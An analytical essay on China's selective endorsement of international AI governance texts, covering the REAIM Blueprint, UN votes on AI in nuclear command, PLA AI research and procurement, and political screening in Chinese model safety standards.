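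But China's explanation depends mostly on the claim that the rules protect the leader's position. If the Blueprint's rules were neutral, it would matter much less who had written them. China has a concrete reason for suspicion, because an American official could cite the Blueprint's clause on "irresponsible actors" to justify further export controls on chips. The white paper doesn't mention the Blueprint, but it warns that rules made by blocs of countries must not become "an excuse for sanctioning and suppressing other nations".

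The most direct Chinese explanation of a refusal came from Jin Liang in the newspaper Beijing Daily after the A Coruña summit. According to Geopolitechs' summary of the article, Jin wrote that "responsible use" was too vague and that the declaration had no mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that had developed military AI early, so the framework could entrench Western technological dominance. He also argued that China needs room to catch up, which is a claim about China's interests more than about fairness.

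China's alternative isn't neutral either. Its UN submission gives no measure of "absolute military advantage", so governments would have to argue about when an ordinary lead becomes an absolute one. A rule against seeking such an advantage would mostly restrain the country that is ahead. Chinese officials may consider that fair, just as they argue in the white paper that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should disarm first. But the United States has little reason to accept such a rule without something in return.

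### Comparing the forums

The forum does not seem to be decisive, because China joined both the Call to Action and the Bletchley Declaration, which came from summits that European governments hosted outside the United Nations. China endorsed the Call to Action even while it was recommending the UN route.

The Seoul summit was much more representative than Bletchley. *CISS Experts Attend the Second REAIM Summit* (2024) counts 96 countries and regions at Seoul and lists Kenya and Singapore among the co-hosts. It comes from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which brought Chinese experts to the summit. A government that cared mainly about broad participation should have found the Blueprint easier to endorse than the Bletchley Declaration.

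China also works outside the United Nations when it suits its interests. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' nuclear export controls, and it agreed on the Lima statement with the United States alone. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, which does not rule out others, and said China was willing to continue the new dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

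The level of detail predicts China's choices better than the forum does.

| | Outside the UN | UN General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly general | Endorsed the Call to Action and the Bletchley Declaration | Voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI |
| More specific | Did not endorse the Blueprint or the A Coruña declaration | Abstained on the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command |

China also abstained on the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, which doesn't fit the pattern because that resolution was mostly general. With so few texts, one exception matters, and China may be warier of some subjects than others.

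Other governments led the work on every text in the table that China supported. This counts against a common American explanation for China's caution. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, told Fox News (2024) that China is "always wary" of agreements it didn't help to design, because it sees them as attempts to limit its military use of AI. His explanation fits the Blueprint better than it fits China's record as a whole.

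### Why a detailed text might be different

Chinese diplomats can reasonably reply to the comparison that a short statement of principle commits a state to little in any forum, whereas a detailed text can set a precedent. China's UN submission allows for this distinction. It welcomes "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties", but says governance frameworks should rest on broad participation and consensus. On this reading, the Call to Action and the Bletchley Declaration were part of the discussion, while the Blueprint began rule-making and should have gone to the United Nations.

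The Blueprint's nuclear clause shows how a precedent could work. A diplomat drafting a UN resolution in 2030 might copy the clause's wording on human involvement in actions that inform a nuclear decision, and point out that about 60 states have already accepted it. China would then have to argue against established language instead of helping to write it. Because China never endorsed the Blueprint, it could at least say that it never agreed to that wording.

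Other governments seem to have had similar worries about detail. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research confirmed to reporters that some in A Coruña were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Sun Malaysia reports that the declaration encouraged countries to share information about how they oversee military AI only "where consistent with national security". A government could have endorsed that clause and still kept its secrets, so concern about later texts is a plausible reason for staying out.

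The argument from precedent still depends on the Blueprint's content. A government that likes a text should want it to become a precedent, wherever it comes from. So China must have disliked something in the Blueprint or hoped for better terms in a later negotiation. The forum would affect China's influence over the wording, but it wouldn't be the underlying objection.

### What the explanation predicts at the UN

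If the forum were the main obstacle, China should support a UN resolution with the Blueprint's content. The closest test in 2025 was Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command, which was similar to the Blueprint's nuclear clause. The United Nations lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as sponsors alongside Mexico, and Brazil and Indonesia among the additional co-sponsors. None of these countries has nuclear weapons or a lead in military AI to protect. China abstained, so a UN forum and sponsors without those advantages were not enough to win its vote.

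The complaint about the rules holds up better under this test. Mexico's resolution urged all nuclear powers to publish the same kind of policy. In the white paper it released four days before the Assembly's final vote, China argues that nuclear powers' forces and policies differ too much for any one measure to suit them all. It would rather the others gave up the option of using nuclear weapons first. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts think this would also address the dangers of AI, because a country that plans only to retaliate is under less pressure to decide quickly and can use a simpler command system. A Chinese diplomat could therefore support human control and still think the resolution dealt with the wrong problem.

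A recorded vote shows how far a government is willing to go in public. On the day China abstained on Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command, it voted against a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear programme in another text. Four days later it co-sponsored a resolution against an arms race in outer space. China could also have opposed or sponsored Mexico's resolution, but it chose to abstain.

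China's reason can't be inferred from its vote. Japan told the committee that it abstained because the text should have balanced the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about malfunctions, which in its view confused general digital risks with those specific to AI. China also abstained on that paragraph. It could have shared either concern, or it could have objected to publishing a policy on its nuclear command system. A vote also isn't evidence of what a country's armed forces will do afterwards.

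China also asks for consensus, although the General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, repeated the request when governments met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, calling for a "consensus-based governance framework with universal participation", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). If consensus means that every state must agree, China could reject any detailed UN text on the grounds that a state objected, even if that state was China. The official explanation would then fit almost any vote China cast.

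A fairer test would be a UN resolution that China had helped to negotiate, with separate votes on the Blueprint's main clauses. If China voted for the clauses on legal reviews and information exchanges but not the one on nuclear weapons, its complaint about the forum would look sincere for most of the Blueprint. If it abstained on every clause, it would be hard to believe that the forum had been the problem in Seoul.

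## The explanation from military secrecy and catching up

Another explanation is that China wants to keep its military options open and its capabilities secret. The PLA counts on AI to help it catch up with the US military. Detailed commitments could rule out systems that the PLA may want, or lead other governments to ask about systems that it already has. A military that thinks it is behind can also benefit from leaving its rival unsure how large the gap is. China can therefore accept a principle such as human control, which barely restricts the PLA and reveals nothing about its systems, while avoiding texts that specify what the principle requires.

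This account combines two motives, keeping options open and keeping secrets, which don't always go together. A government might openly defend its right to automate early warning, or it might have no such plan and still refuse to discuss its computers. China's record on nuclear weapons fits the first motive better than the second. But no Chinese official appears to have given either as the reason for not endorsing the Blueprint.

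### Intelligentization in PLA writing

In 2020, Xi Jinping summed up the PLA's modernization as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Mechanization supplies enough modern weapons, and informatization connects them and collects their data. Intelligentization then uses AI to sort the data, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons. Xi wants a world-class military by mid-century.

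In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at the American research organisation RAND reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. They take Xi's goal to mean matching or overtaking the US military. Some PLA authors hope for more than parity. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, writes of creating "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries".

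Many of the articles are about the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Two authors from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command describe a system that works like a ride-hailing app. Commanders would issue a live list of targets instead of deciding in advance which unit attacks which target. Software would then compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do and assign the strikes. The two authors call this "autonomously closing the kill chain", and in the passage that Wang and colleagues translate, there is no obvious point at which an officer would approve a strike. China's diplomats, by contrast, promise that relevant weapons will stay under human control.

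PLA researchers are working on many parts of such a system. They have published methods for recognising what an enemy radar is doing, tracking ships, and predicting whether an approaching drone is a scout, an attacker or a decoy. In January 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that researchers at Fu's university were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones, which divide the tasks among themselves.

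The PLA tells the public much more about using AI for logistics than for faster attack decisions or cooperation between machines. Chinese media describe in some depth how PLA units use AI to run warehouses and deliver supplies. For the other two uses, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussions in PLA publications and no published results. The work may be secret, or it may still be at an early stage.

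### What the PLA is trying to buy

The PLA also publishes requests for proposals, inviting companies to bid for work. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. It concentrates on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

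| Task | What the PLA asked for |
|---|---|
| Following world events | Software that combines news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension |
| Commanding uncrewed systems | Simultaneous control of more than 80 airborne systems over distances of more than 200 miles |
| Finding ships and submarines | Technology to detect US naval forces on and under the sea |
| Space operations | Technology to counter US space-based systems |
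| Psychological operations | Tools to make and detect deepfakes |
| Guarding bases | Systems that recognise people by their faces or the way they walk |

The requests show what the PLA wants, which may be quite different from what it has. Most involved small budgets and deadlines of a few months, so the PLA was probably experimenting. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, and they had no access to classified documents.

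Even so, an army trying to hide its interest in AI would probably not have published these requests. Probasco and colleagues call them "strikingly explicit" and suggest that the PLA wanted to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defence industry. Many such suppliers win contracts. CSET found that 1,560 organisations won at least one of 2,857 AI-related contracts in the same two years. Of the 338 that won two or more, nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, although state-owned companies and established research institutes still lead the field. The South China Morning Post reported that one of the newer suppliers, a drone maker in Chengdu, sold the PLA a full combat system.

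The PLA can't buy from hundreds of new companies without telling them what it needs. But the requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues don't cite them individually because the documents are sensitive. Other researchers therefore can't easily check the findings.

### The weaknesses that Chinese authors admit

PLA researchers are fairly frank about what could go wrong. The most basic problem is a shortage of realistic data. Underwater sensors have limited range, few datasets describe underwater conditions, and complex air combat may not supply enough examples either. The researchers propose collecting more data, generating artificial data and designing software that can learn from less.

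They also worry about communications, because a swarm of drones has to share information while an enemy tries to jam its signals. Other articles warn of backdoors, false signals that could deceive the software, and hallucinations. One warns that officers could end up in "information cocoons", seeing only the explanations the software gives them.

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) found similar concerns among Chinese defence experts, who doubted the quality of the PLA's sensors, technical standards, and testing and evaluation methods. Many also feared that unreliable military AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack friendly forces. Wang and colleagues, however, found little attention to escalation in the PLA literature. The two reviews covered different articles, so this contrast doesn't show that Chinese experts have become less worried.

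The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for things that many of its officers struggle to do, such as judging a situation independently, making their own operational decisions and dealing with the unexpected. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees AI that supports decisions as a way to compensate for these weaknesses.

Human control is harder when an officer relies on software because he finds it difficult to judge a situation himself, since he will have trouble noticing when the software is wrong. The PLA could promise that no strike will go ahead without his approval, but it would find it much harder to promise that he will judge each one independently. A general principle of human control would not expose this problem, but detailed standards might.

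Chinese experts also think that China is behind. Sam Bresnick, who wrote the 2024 CSET report, told Lawfare that these experts feared the gap with the US might be widening, although they hoped to overtake it in the longer term. An older CSET study found that Chinese experts rated American AI capabilities above China's. Bresnick adds that China depends on foreign chips for high-end AI and that the PLA's centralized decision-making may limit how much it gains from the technology. These assessments may be out of date, and researchers who want funding have some reason to emphasize how far behind their country is.

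### Why a weaker force may want to keep its rival guessing

A weaker force may fear transparency because it has more to lose than a stronger one if its weaknesses are exposed. A stronger force can often win even when its enemy knows some of its weaknesses, and showing its strength may deter an attack. The PLA wants technology that can find American submarines, but its researchers lack underwater data. If China explained how it tests such a system and where the system fails, the US Navy would learn where its submarines could hide. Without that information, the navy has to plan for the possibility that the system works. A rival can use even the PLA's requests for proposals. After reading them, Probasco and colleagues advised Washington to invest in deception and other ways of defeating China's sensors.

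Stronger states also worry about disclosure, as Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. It is very hard to tell from the outside whether a drone or satellite uses AI, so inspectors would need to examine the system closely. Kahl thinks this much transparency could create fears of espionage, or real vulnerabilities, that discourage either country from cooperating.

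Secrecy also has a drawback, because a rival that can't see what the PLA has may assume the worst. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, warned that China could surprise the United States with secret breakthroughs and urged the US government to prepare, according to the South China Morning Post. Any American preparations would make it harder for the PLA to catch up. In another reply to Sisson's article, Xiao (2025), the Tsinghua scholar, describes US–China competition in AI as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

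The PLA doesn't hide everything. It displayed uncrewed weapons at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and the official media advertised how advanced they were. Spectators could see the weapons but not how well their software worked. CSET had already written, in a study of the PLA's purchases in 2020, that the PLA talks openly about wanting to use AI for military advantage but "prefers to keep a close hold over its actual, technical capabilities".

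### Motives on record and motives that analysts infer

The PLA's wish to catch up and its main technical worries are well documented. Their link to China's refusal of particular texts is much less certain. The closest thing to a Chinese statement of this link is Jin Liang's article on the A Coruña declaration in Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee.

According to Geopolitechs's summary, Jin wrote that China was catching up rapidly in military AI and needed room to research, develop and deploy systems independently, without "unreasonable rules" or outside interference in its security. This supports the idea that China wants to keep its options open. But the article is press commentary about a declaration that China declined to endorse seventeen months after the Blueprint. In its account of the same summit, the Foreign Ministry does not say that China needs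 such room.

Jin also discusses secrecy, but as a problem for both countries. Military AI involves secrets, so it is very hard to verify whether anyone is following the rules. Each government therefore fears that the other will break them and gain an advantage, although both might be safer if both complied. Jin calls this a prisoner's dilemma. This dilemma would be a serious obstacle to a treaty, but it is a weaker reason to reject a declaration that let governments withhold information on national security grounds.

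Jin accuses only the United States of deliberate ambiguity, saying that it avoids clear obligations so that it can stay vague about autonomous weapons and AI in battlefield decisions. He doesn't say that China benefits from being vague, so the idea that China has this motive remains an inference by outside analysts. They may still be correct, since a government that wanted to keep its rival guessing would be unlikely to say so.

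### One nuclear promise in three settings

Human control of nuclear weapons is a useful test, because China faced three versions of a commitment to it between September 2024 and December 2025. RSIS confirms that China abstained in the General Assembly's final vote on the last, resolution 80/23.

| | Blueprint | Lima statement | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's choice | Did not endorse | Agreed | Abstained |
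| What humans must control | The decision and the actions critical to informing and executing it | The decision | The whole command, control and communications system |
| Audience | Governments at an international summit | The United States | All UN members |
| American choice | Endorsed | Agreed | Voted against |
| Information requested | Nothing specific on nuclear systems | None | Published policies and voluntary reports on how states carry them out |

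The difference in audience fits the secrecy explanation. In Lima, China and one rival, the United States, made the same promise to each other, and either could privately question the other about a suspected breach. Under the Blueprint or the resolution, governments with no nuclear weapons and no secrets of their own at stake could also ask China to explain itself.

Reciprocity is a less helpful explanation. The United States endorsed both the Blueprint and the Lima statement, so China can't have refused the Blueprint because Washington was unwilling to accept the same commitment. Reciprocity could explain why China abstained on the resolution. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, so by voting yes China would have accepted a standard that all its nuclear rivals had declined.

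Concern about requests for information would also explain China's position on the resolution better than its position on the Blueprint, whose nuclear clause requested no information. Publishing a policy could reveal something about how a country's nuclear command works. But the UN General Assembly resolution made an allowance for national security, so China could have voted for it and still kept its secrets.

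A concern about scope is consistent with all three choices, since China accepted only the version limited to the decision itself. China may want to keep the option of automating early warning or the transmission of orders, but its choices don't show that it plans to. Wang and colleagues describe research on finding and identifying radars, aircraft, ships and underwater threats, not incoming nuclear missiles.

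Other governments' explanations also suggest a wish to keep options open. According to RSIS, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the resolution ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. RSIS says China's reasoning was similar but doesn't quote it. In the United Nations transcript, India says that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons, but that AI could improve the systems around those weapons. Pakistan came closer to an argument from secrecy when it objected that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear powers manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

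Neither secrecy nor the wish to catch up explains why China made a promise in Lima that, by American accounts, it had refused to make that summer. The promise would not have required China to reveal anything on either occasion, and there is no sign that its military needs changed in between. China may have cared more about improving relations with Washington or getting a joint statement from the last meeting with Biden. The comparison is also limited because China may have objected to the Blueprint for reasons unrelated to the nuclear clause.

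Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who also replied to Sisson, explains why a narrow promise may be easy to make. He argues that human control has to be demonstrable, because the people nominally in control often do little more than give formal approval. To demonstrate human control, China and the United States would each have to show how much time its leaders have, what information they see and whether they could realistically reject the software's advice. These are among the details a nuclear power would most want to keep secret.

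### What endorsing a non-binding text could cost

The main objection to this account is that the Blueprint could not force China to reveal anything, and Fortune (2024) noted that it specified no punishment for violations. China could have endorsed it and still kept its programmes secret and continued to develop whatever it wanted.

The usual reply is that a non-binding norm can become a standard for later criticism. Suppose China had endorsed the Blueprint before CCTV reported on the operator with more than 200 drones. At the next summit, another government could have asked whether lawyers had reviewed the system and how one person could supervise so many drones on several missions at once. A full answer would have revealed how much the drones do on their own. If China had declined to answer, critics could have accused it of ignoring a text it had endorsed.

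RSIS similarly suggests that the nuclear powers that voted against resolution 80/23 wanted to guard against new expectations about how they should behave. This makes the concern plausible for a nuclear power, but it is again an inference about motives, and China abstained rather than voting against the resolution.

The reply has a weakness, because critics can already ask China most of these questions. A foreign diplomat asking about the 200 drones could cite China's own papers on human control and the law of war. Endorsing the Blueprint would therefore have added the most pressure on legal reviews, exchanges of information and the systems that support nuclear decisions, where China has promised least. China's refusal makes more sense as a way to avoid those commitments than as a way to avoid all scrutiny.

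Governments can also share some information without exposing their weaknesses. Kahl suggests that China and the United States exchange their principles for testing military AI and describe the testing process without sharing code. He also proposes that they notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms. Sun would like advance notice of deployments and reports after operations, which would require more openness than the Blueprint did. Xiao is more cautious. He wants both countries to define the sensitive areas where they can't cooperate, avoid continually expanding them, and then work together on less sensitive subjects such as safety principles and best practices. An exchange on testing procedures could be sensitive or not, depending on how much detail the PLA was prepared to give.

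## The explanation from institutions and incentives

China may not have made a single, considered decision to reject the Blueprint, although the explanations based on fairness and secrecy both depend on one. Different Chinese bodies handle civilian and military AI, and each may do what benefits it. Regulators, universities and companies gain from foreign contacts on civilian safety, while the PLA would bear most of the burden of a detailed military commitment and get little in return.

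The civilian half of this explanation is fairly easy to document, but the military half relies mostly on inference because China hasn't disclosed how it reached its position on the Blueprint.

### How China forms a position on civilian AI

Chinese regulators draw on many outsiders when they write rules for civilian AI. They did so for the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese diplomats could then present abroad.

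Some Chinese researchers also meet foreign experts regularly. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution between October 2019 and June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). The center also works with the Red Cross and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance commission research from it, so an American proposal for testing models, raised at a workshop, could reach a ministry in Beijing through a commissioned report.

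Chinese officials have a practical reason to keep these contacts going. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and safety specialists have much of the knowledge about frontier AI risks, but governments make policy and manage crises. Xiao also warns that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly.

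### How China forms a position on military AI

The diplomats in the Foreign Ministry's arms control department know treaty language and voting procedure, but they don't run weapons programmes. Before accepting a clause on legal reviews or testing, they would need to know what the PLA does now and what it may want to do later. The PLA presumably has a say in these decisions, though China doesn't publish how the ministry and the PLA consult or who prevails when they disagree.

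This process would have made the Blueprint harder to approve than the Call to Action. A diplomat can consult few people before agreeing that armies should use AI responsibly. But requiring human involvement in every action that informs a nuclear decision would affect the officers in charge of early warning, communications and missiles, and any of them might object. An official without clear instructions would have found it safest not to endorse the text. China could therefore have endorsed the Call to Action and not the Blueprint without anyone in Beijing changing their mind.

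Chinese scholars' writing gives this explanation some support. Qi Haotian of Peking University, a contributor to the volume by Xiao and colleagues, says Track Two talks have had a tangible effect on policy. He wants both countries to "break through bureaucratic barriers" and bring the resulting ideas into military decisions. In the same volume, Sun Chenghao advises the two countries not to rush into substantive military talks and sees much more room for cooperation on civilian AI. But his reasons are the sensitivity of nuclear weapons and a lack of trust, so his advice supports the secrecy explanation at least as well.

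The PLA does have foreign contacts. Nearly 2,000 representatives, scholars and observers attended the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, in September 2026 (People's Daily Online, *China urges joint efforts to address security challenges as int'l forum closes*, 2026). One of them was Lampros Stergioulas, a data scientist from The Hague who holds a UNESCO chair in AI and was attending for the third time (Feng and Shen, *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, 2026). But a large conference is a poor substitute for 14 rounds of talks between the same two institutions. The officers who buy and test the PLA's AI systems have no comparable public series of meetings with their foreign counterparts.

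### Who represented China

| Meeting | Subject | Known Chinese representatives |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | Tan Jian, ambassador to the Netherlands |
| Talks with the US, Geneva, May 2024 | Risks of advanced AI | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | A government delegation; experts from Tsinghua also attended |
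| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI | Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department |
| AI dialogue with the US, New York, September 2026 | Risks and benefits of AI | Vice Premier He Lifeng |

All the representatives whose names are known were diplomats or economic officials. It isn't publicly known whether a serving PLA officer attended any of these meetings. Governments seldom publish full lists of delegates, and a delegation on arms control could easily include a military adviser whom nobody mentions. Even a full list would not show how much influence the PLA had, since the PLA could have set China's limits before the delegation left Beijing.

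He Lifeng's role probably affected what the two governments could discuss in 2026. He chaired the September session with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. He runs trade talks and has no authority over the PLA, so he would have had to refer any American proposal on military drones to others in Beijing. But Beijing may have chosen him simply as a counterpart to Bessent, in which case the American choice of negotiator also helped keep the talks civilian.

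The Chinese plans for the next round would suit regulators and companies. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* summarises a post of 2 October by a social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV, which cited Chinese negotiators on three subjects:

- how to classify risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
- which incidents the governments must report to each other, how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't;
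- how to involve more countries in the discussion of AI.

None of the three is specifically about armed forces. United Daily News reported in November that the governments had scheduled the round for the 27th and were still working out who would take part.

### What China gains from civilian engagement

China gains some influence over standards. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). For example, if the two governments decided that an escaped AI agent was a major incident only when it caused damage, developers would have far fewer cases to report than if every escape counted. Other countries might then adopt the same definition. But China was slow to use this opportunity.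 In early September Xiao complained that Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the dialogue and was letting the United States propose many of the subjects. The CCTV account published its list about a month later.

Civilian engagement also helps China's standing in developing countries. China has now launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Xiao says some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains. China also promotes open-source models, which Business Standard describes as cheaper but slightly less advanced. A ministry in Africa or Southeast Asia that wants to build on such a model will ask whether it is safe, so work on AI safety can help Chinese companies find users.

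A third benefit is that China gains an argument against American export controls. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI must always stay under human control and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Chinese diplomats can point to their cooperation on safety when they argue that Washington uses security as a pretext for holding China back. The argument has brought little relief so far. On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, The Straits Times reported.

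China also wants many of these rules at home. In the same speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, another contributor to the Tsinghua volume, describes China's approach as spreading AI through the economy and public services rather than relying entirely on the most advanced models. That plan requires AI that works reliably in factories and offices. So when Chinese officials promise abroad to keep civilian AI controllable, they are mostly promising what they already want from their own companies.

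These incentives also help explain why China's civilian record is stronger on declarations than on checks. Zhipu gained a place among the world's leading developers by signing the Seoul commitments, and publishing its risk thresholds would have brought it scrutiny but little extra prestige. The incentives explain less well why China did not join the Seoul ministers' statement on severe AI risks in May 2024. The statement was civilian and would have offered much the same benefits as the Bletchley Declaration, so having civilian bodies with foreign contacts was evidently not enough for China to join.

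### What the PLA could gain from a military commitment

The clearest gain would be a lower risk of accidental conflict. Qi suggests a channel through which the two sides could check whether a dangerous anomaly is real or faked, and whether it is spreading. They would exchange a few facts, such as the time window, how confident they are about who was responsible and what they have done to contain the problem. They would leave blame for later.

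Suppose a Chinese drone swarm lost contact with its operators near Taiwan and drifted towards an American destroyer. If the PLA quickly reported a software fault and said the drones would run out of fuel in 12 minutes, the captain might wait instead of firing, and the PLA would avoid a fight it hadn't planned. But the PLA would have to admit the fault, and the US Navy would have to believe the report. That requires an arrangement between the two militaries, which endorsing the Blueprint would not have created.

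Endorsing the Blueprint would also have given China little influence over the United States. The United States endorsed it without China, so China could benefit from any resulting restraint without accepting the text. China could also express its support for human control in its own words, through its own papers and UN votes. To get a limit on something it particularly fears, such as the use of AI in American missile defence, it would have to bargain with the United States directly. Qi thinks neither country is likely to give up a military advantage in AI on its own initiative.

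The PLA already has other ways to build relationships abroad. At the Xiangshan Forum, Defence Minister Dong Jun offered foreign militaries joint exercises, training, equipment and technology, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow*. None of these offers requires China to accept limits on its military AI. Detailed standards might even hinder arms sales, because customers could ask for test results that the PLA would rather keep secret.

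### Dong Jun's call for dialogue

Dong's speech at the forum on 16 September 2026 is the best evidence that China's military is willing to talk about AI. He warned that countries could militarise and misuse emerging technologies, and urged them to "actively engage in security dialogues" on AI, outer space and the deep sea. He also called for more risk assessment, exchanges of experience and rule-making.

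Some of Dong's speech is close to the REAIM texts, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese defence officials refuse to discuss military AI. At a dinner the evening before, Vice President Han Zheng had called for faster rule-making on emerging technologies, so Dong was probably following an agreed government line.

But Dong had limited power to act on what he said. Business Standard calls him China's "top military diplomat", which is accurate because the Defence Ministry deals with foreign militaries and doesn't command the PLA. *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes him as saying that in security governance "action is the key and outcomes the ultimate measure", but the press reports of his speech mention no draft text, date or specific partner for talks on military AI.

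The outcomes since then have been modest. The Chinese and American governments held an AI dialogue that weekend, but as part of their trade talks. Neither has said that their planned memorandum on military crises will cover AI. China does not seem to have publicly proposed a separate dialogue on military AI since Dong's speech.

The United States didn't make a response any easier. The Pentagon had planned to send Cynthia Carras, its principal director for China, to the forum, but she withdrew a few days before it began. Brigadier General Stacy Kihara of the American embassy in Beijing led the delegation instead.

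Talks with Washington may also be the wrong measure, because much of Dong's audience came from elsewhere. He met defence officials from North Korea, Mauritania, Gabon and Somalia as the forum ended. According to Yeni Şafak's *China defense chief calls for consensus on security, AI cooperation*, he also offered to share China's experience of "building and governing its military" with other countries. Any resulting exchanges on AI might never become public.

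### Could Xi have overruled them?

The main objection to the institutional account is that Xi leads both the Communist Party and the Central Military Commission, so no diplomat or general could have stopped him if he had wanted China to endorse the Blueprint. He agreed on the nuclear statement with Biden and on opening the AI dialogue with Trump. People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirms the agreement with Trump. Xi's general message also reaches the PLA, since the armed forces' English-language news site, China Military, carried his July remarks on human control.

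Defenders of this explanation can reply that leaders decide only the few questions that reach them. Xi and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue, but officials had to choose its subjects and negotiate definitions of serious incidents. The Blueprint was a non-binding text from a ministerial summit, so it may never have reached Xi. In that case, the department and the officers who reviewed it would in effect have made China's decision.

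This reply is more convincing for the Seoul summit than for the A Coruña one. The foreign press covered China's first refusal widely, and Beijing had seventeen months to consider the matter before it declined to endorse the next declaration. Xi can also give the Defence Ministry a mandate for talks on military AI at any time. Even if the original split between civilian and military AI came about by default, he has had the chance to change it and apparently hasn't.

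The understanding that Bessent says Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen could be a better test. Udinmwen points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major military actions and how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a conflict.

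Defence officials would have to do much of this work. If Xi told them to negotiate and they soon agreed on definitions with the Americans, the lack of a mandate would look like it had been the main obstacle. If they still refused to discuss details despite clear orders, secrecy would be the better explanation.

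## The view that the contrast is overstated or not peculiar to China

Sceptics object to the contrast on two grounds. First, they say China's openness on civilian AI safety has little substance, because the texts are non-binding, much of the testing screens for political content, and outsiders can check very little. Second, they say most military powers keep military AI apart from civilian AI safety, so China's caution needs no special explanation. The first objection is largely right about Chinese testing, but it doesn't explain why China turned down military texts that were just as weak. The second was only partly true in 2024 but has become much more convincing, because in 2025 and 2026 the United States rejected more of the international discussion of military AI than China did.

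### Political content in Chinese safety tests

Alex Colville makes the most detailed case for the first objection in a China Media Project analysis of the CAC's March 2025 standards. The standards, which took effect that November, require companies to filter their training data, standardise how workers label it, and "red-team" their models by asking them test questions to check whether their answers are "safe". The bank of at least 2,000 questions must cover every kind of content the service generates, in every language it supports.

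Sample questions that went on sale in 2024 as a supplement to the standard, written with help from a key body in the drafting process, give an idea of what counts as a safe answer. They test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity", and academic research or public artwork as possible forms of terrorism and extremism. A company must file a model with the CAC and meet the standards before it can legally launch the model in China, so a chatbot that fails on these subjects may never reach the public.

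Colville also put a question of this kind to three Chinese models, asking them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 recommended none, and said instead that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but also recommended government initiatives. Colville reached the DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, an outside service, so a filter on DeepSeek's own website can't have produced the answer. DeepSeek had probably trained the model to respond that way. The test was very small, but the results are what one would expect from the standards.

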